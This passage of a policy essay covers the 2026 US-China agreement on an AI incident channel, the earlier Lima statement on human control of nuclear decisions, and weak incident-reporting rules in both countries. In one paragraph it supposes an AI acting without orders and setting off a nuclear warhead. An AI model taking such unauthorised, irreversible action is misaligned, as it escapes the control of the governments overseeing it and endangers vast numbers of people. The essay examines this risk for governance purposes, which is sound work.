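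In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to add a communication channel for AI and to hold a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one refers to a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese one to AI incidents. Officials had already held a first exchange during trade talks in the United States that month, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and they planned another for November.

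US and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the Lima statement as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI up to then. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

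The new channel was still unfinished in November. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a speech that the United States and China were setting up a direct way to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. On 17 November EconoTimes noted that no public statement explained who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. The article also described Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this lack of shared criteria left room for one side to misread a technical event as an attack.

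Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to China's account in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

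That understanding limits what governments allow AI to decide, so it would not restrain an AI that acted without orders. If A had promised to keep humans in charge, it might even delay admitting that an AI had set off one of its warheads, because B could accuse it of breaking its word.

The public wording for the channel does not mention nuclear weapons. Bessent spoke of incidents involving either country's own models, so A could properly use the channel only once it knew that an AI was responsible and whose it was, which could take weeks in the scenario. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow requires a warning while the incident is still unexplained, but it does not bind China. Some experts wanted Washington and Beijing to declare nuclear systems off limits, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Until they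 settle what the channel covers, the first call about an unexplained explosion would have to go through one of their older links.

Al-Sayed compares the plan with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 and which still exchange arms-control notifications around the clock. That system works partly because each government reports on its own weapons, whereas with AI a government may first have to get the facts from a company.

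*Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, finds this problem in both the United States and China. No American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. The voluntary accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines. The main American agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, about a sixth of its British counterpart's. China's government has much more power over its companies, but it divides supervision among several agencies, and many of the best Chinese specialists work at institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records.

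An American or Chinese leader who called within the hour might therefore truthfully say that he knew of no AI incident, even if the company responsible found one in its logs days later.
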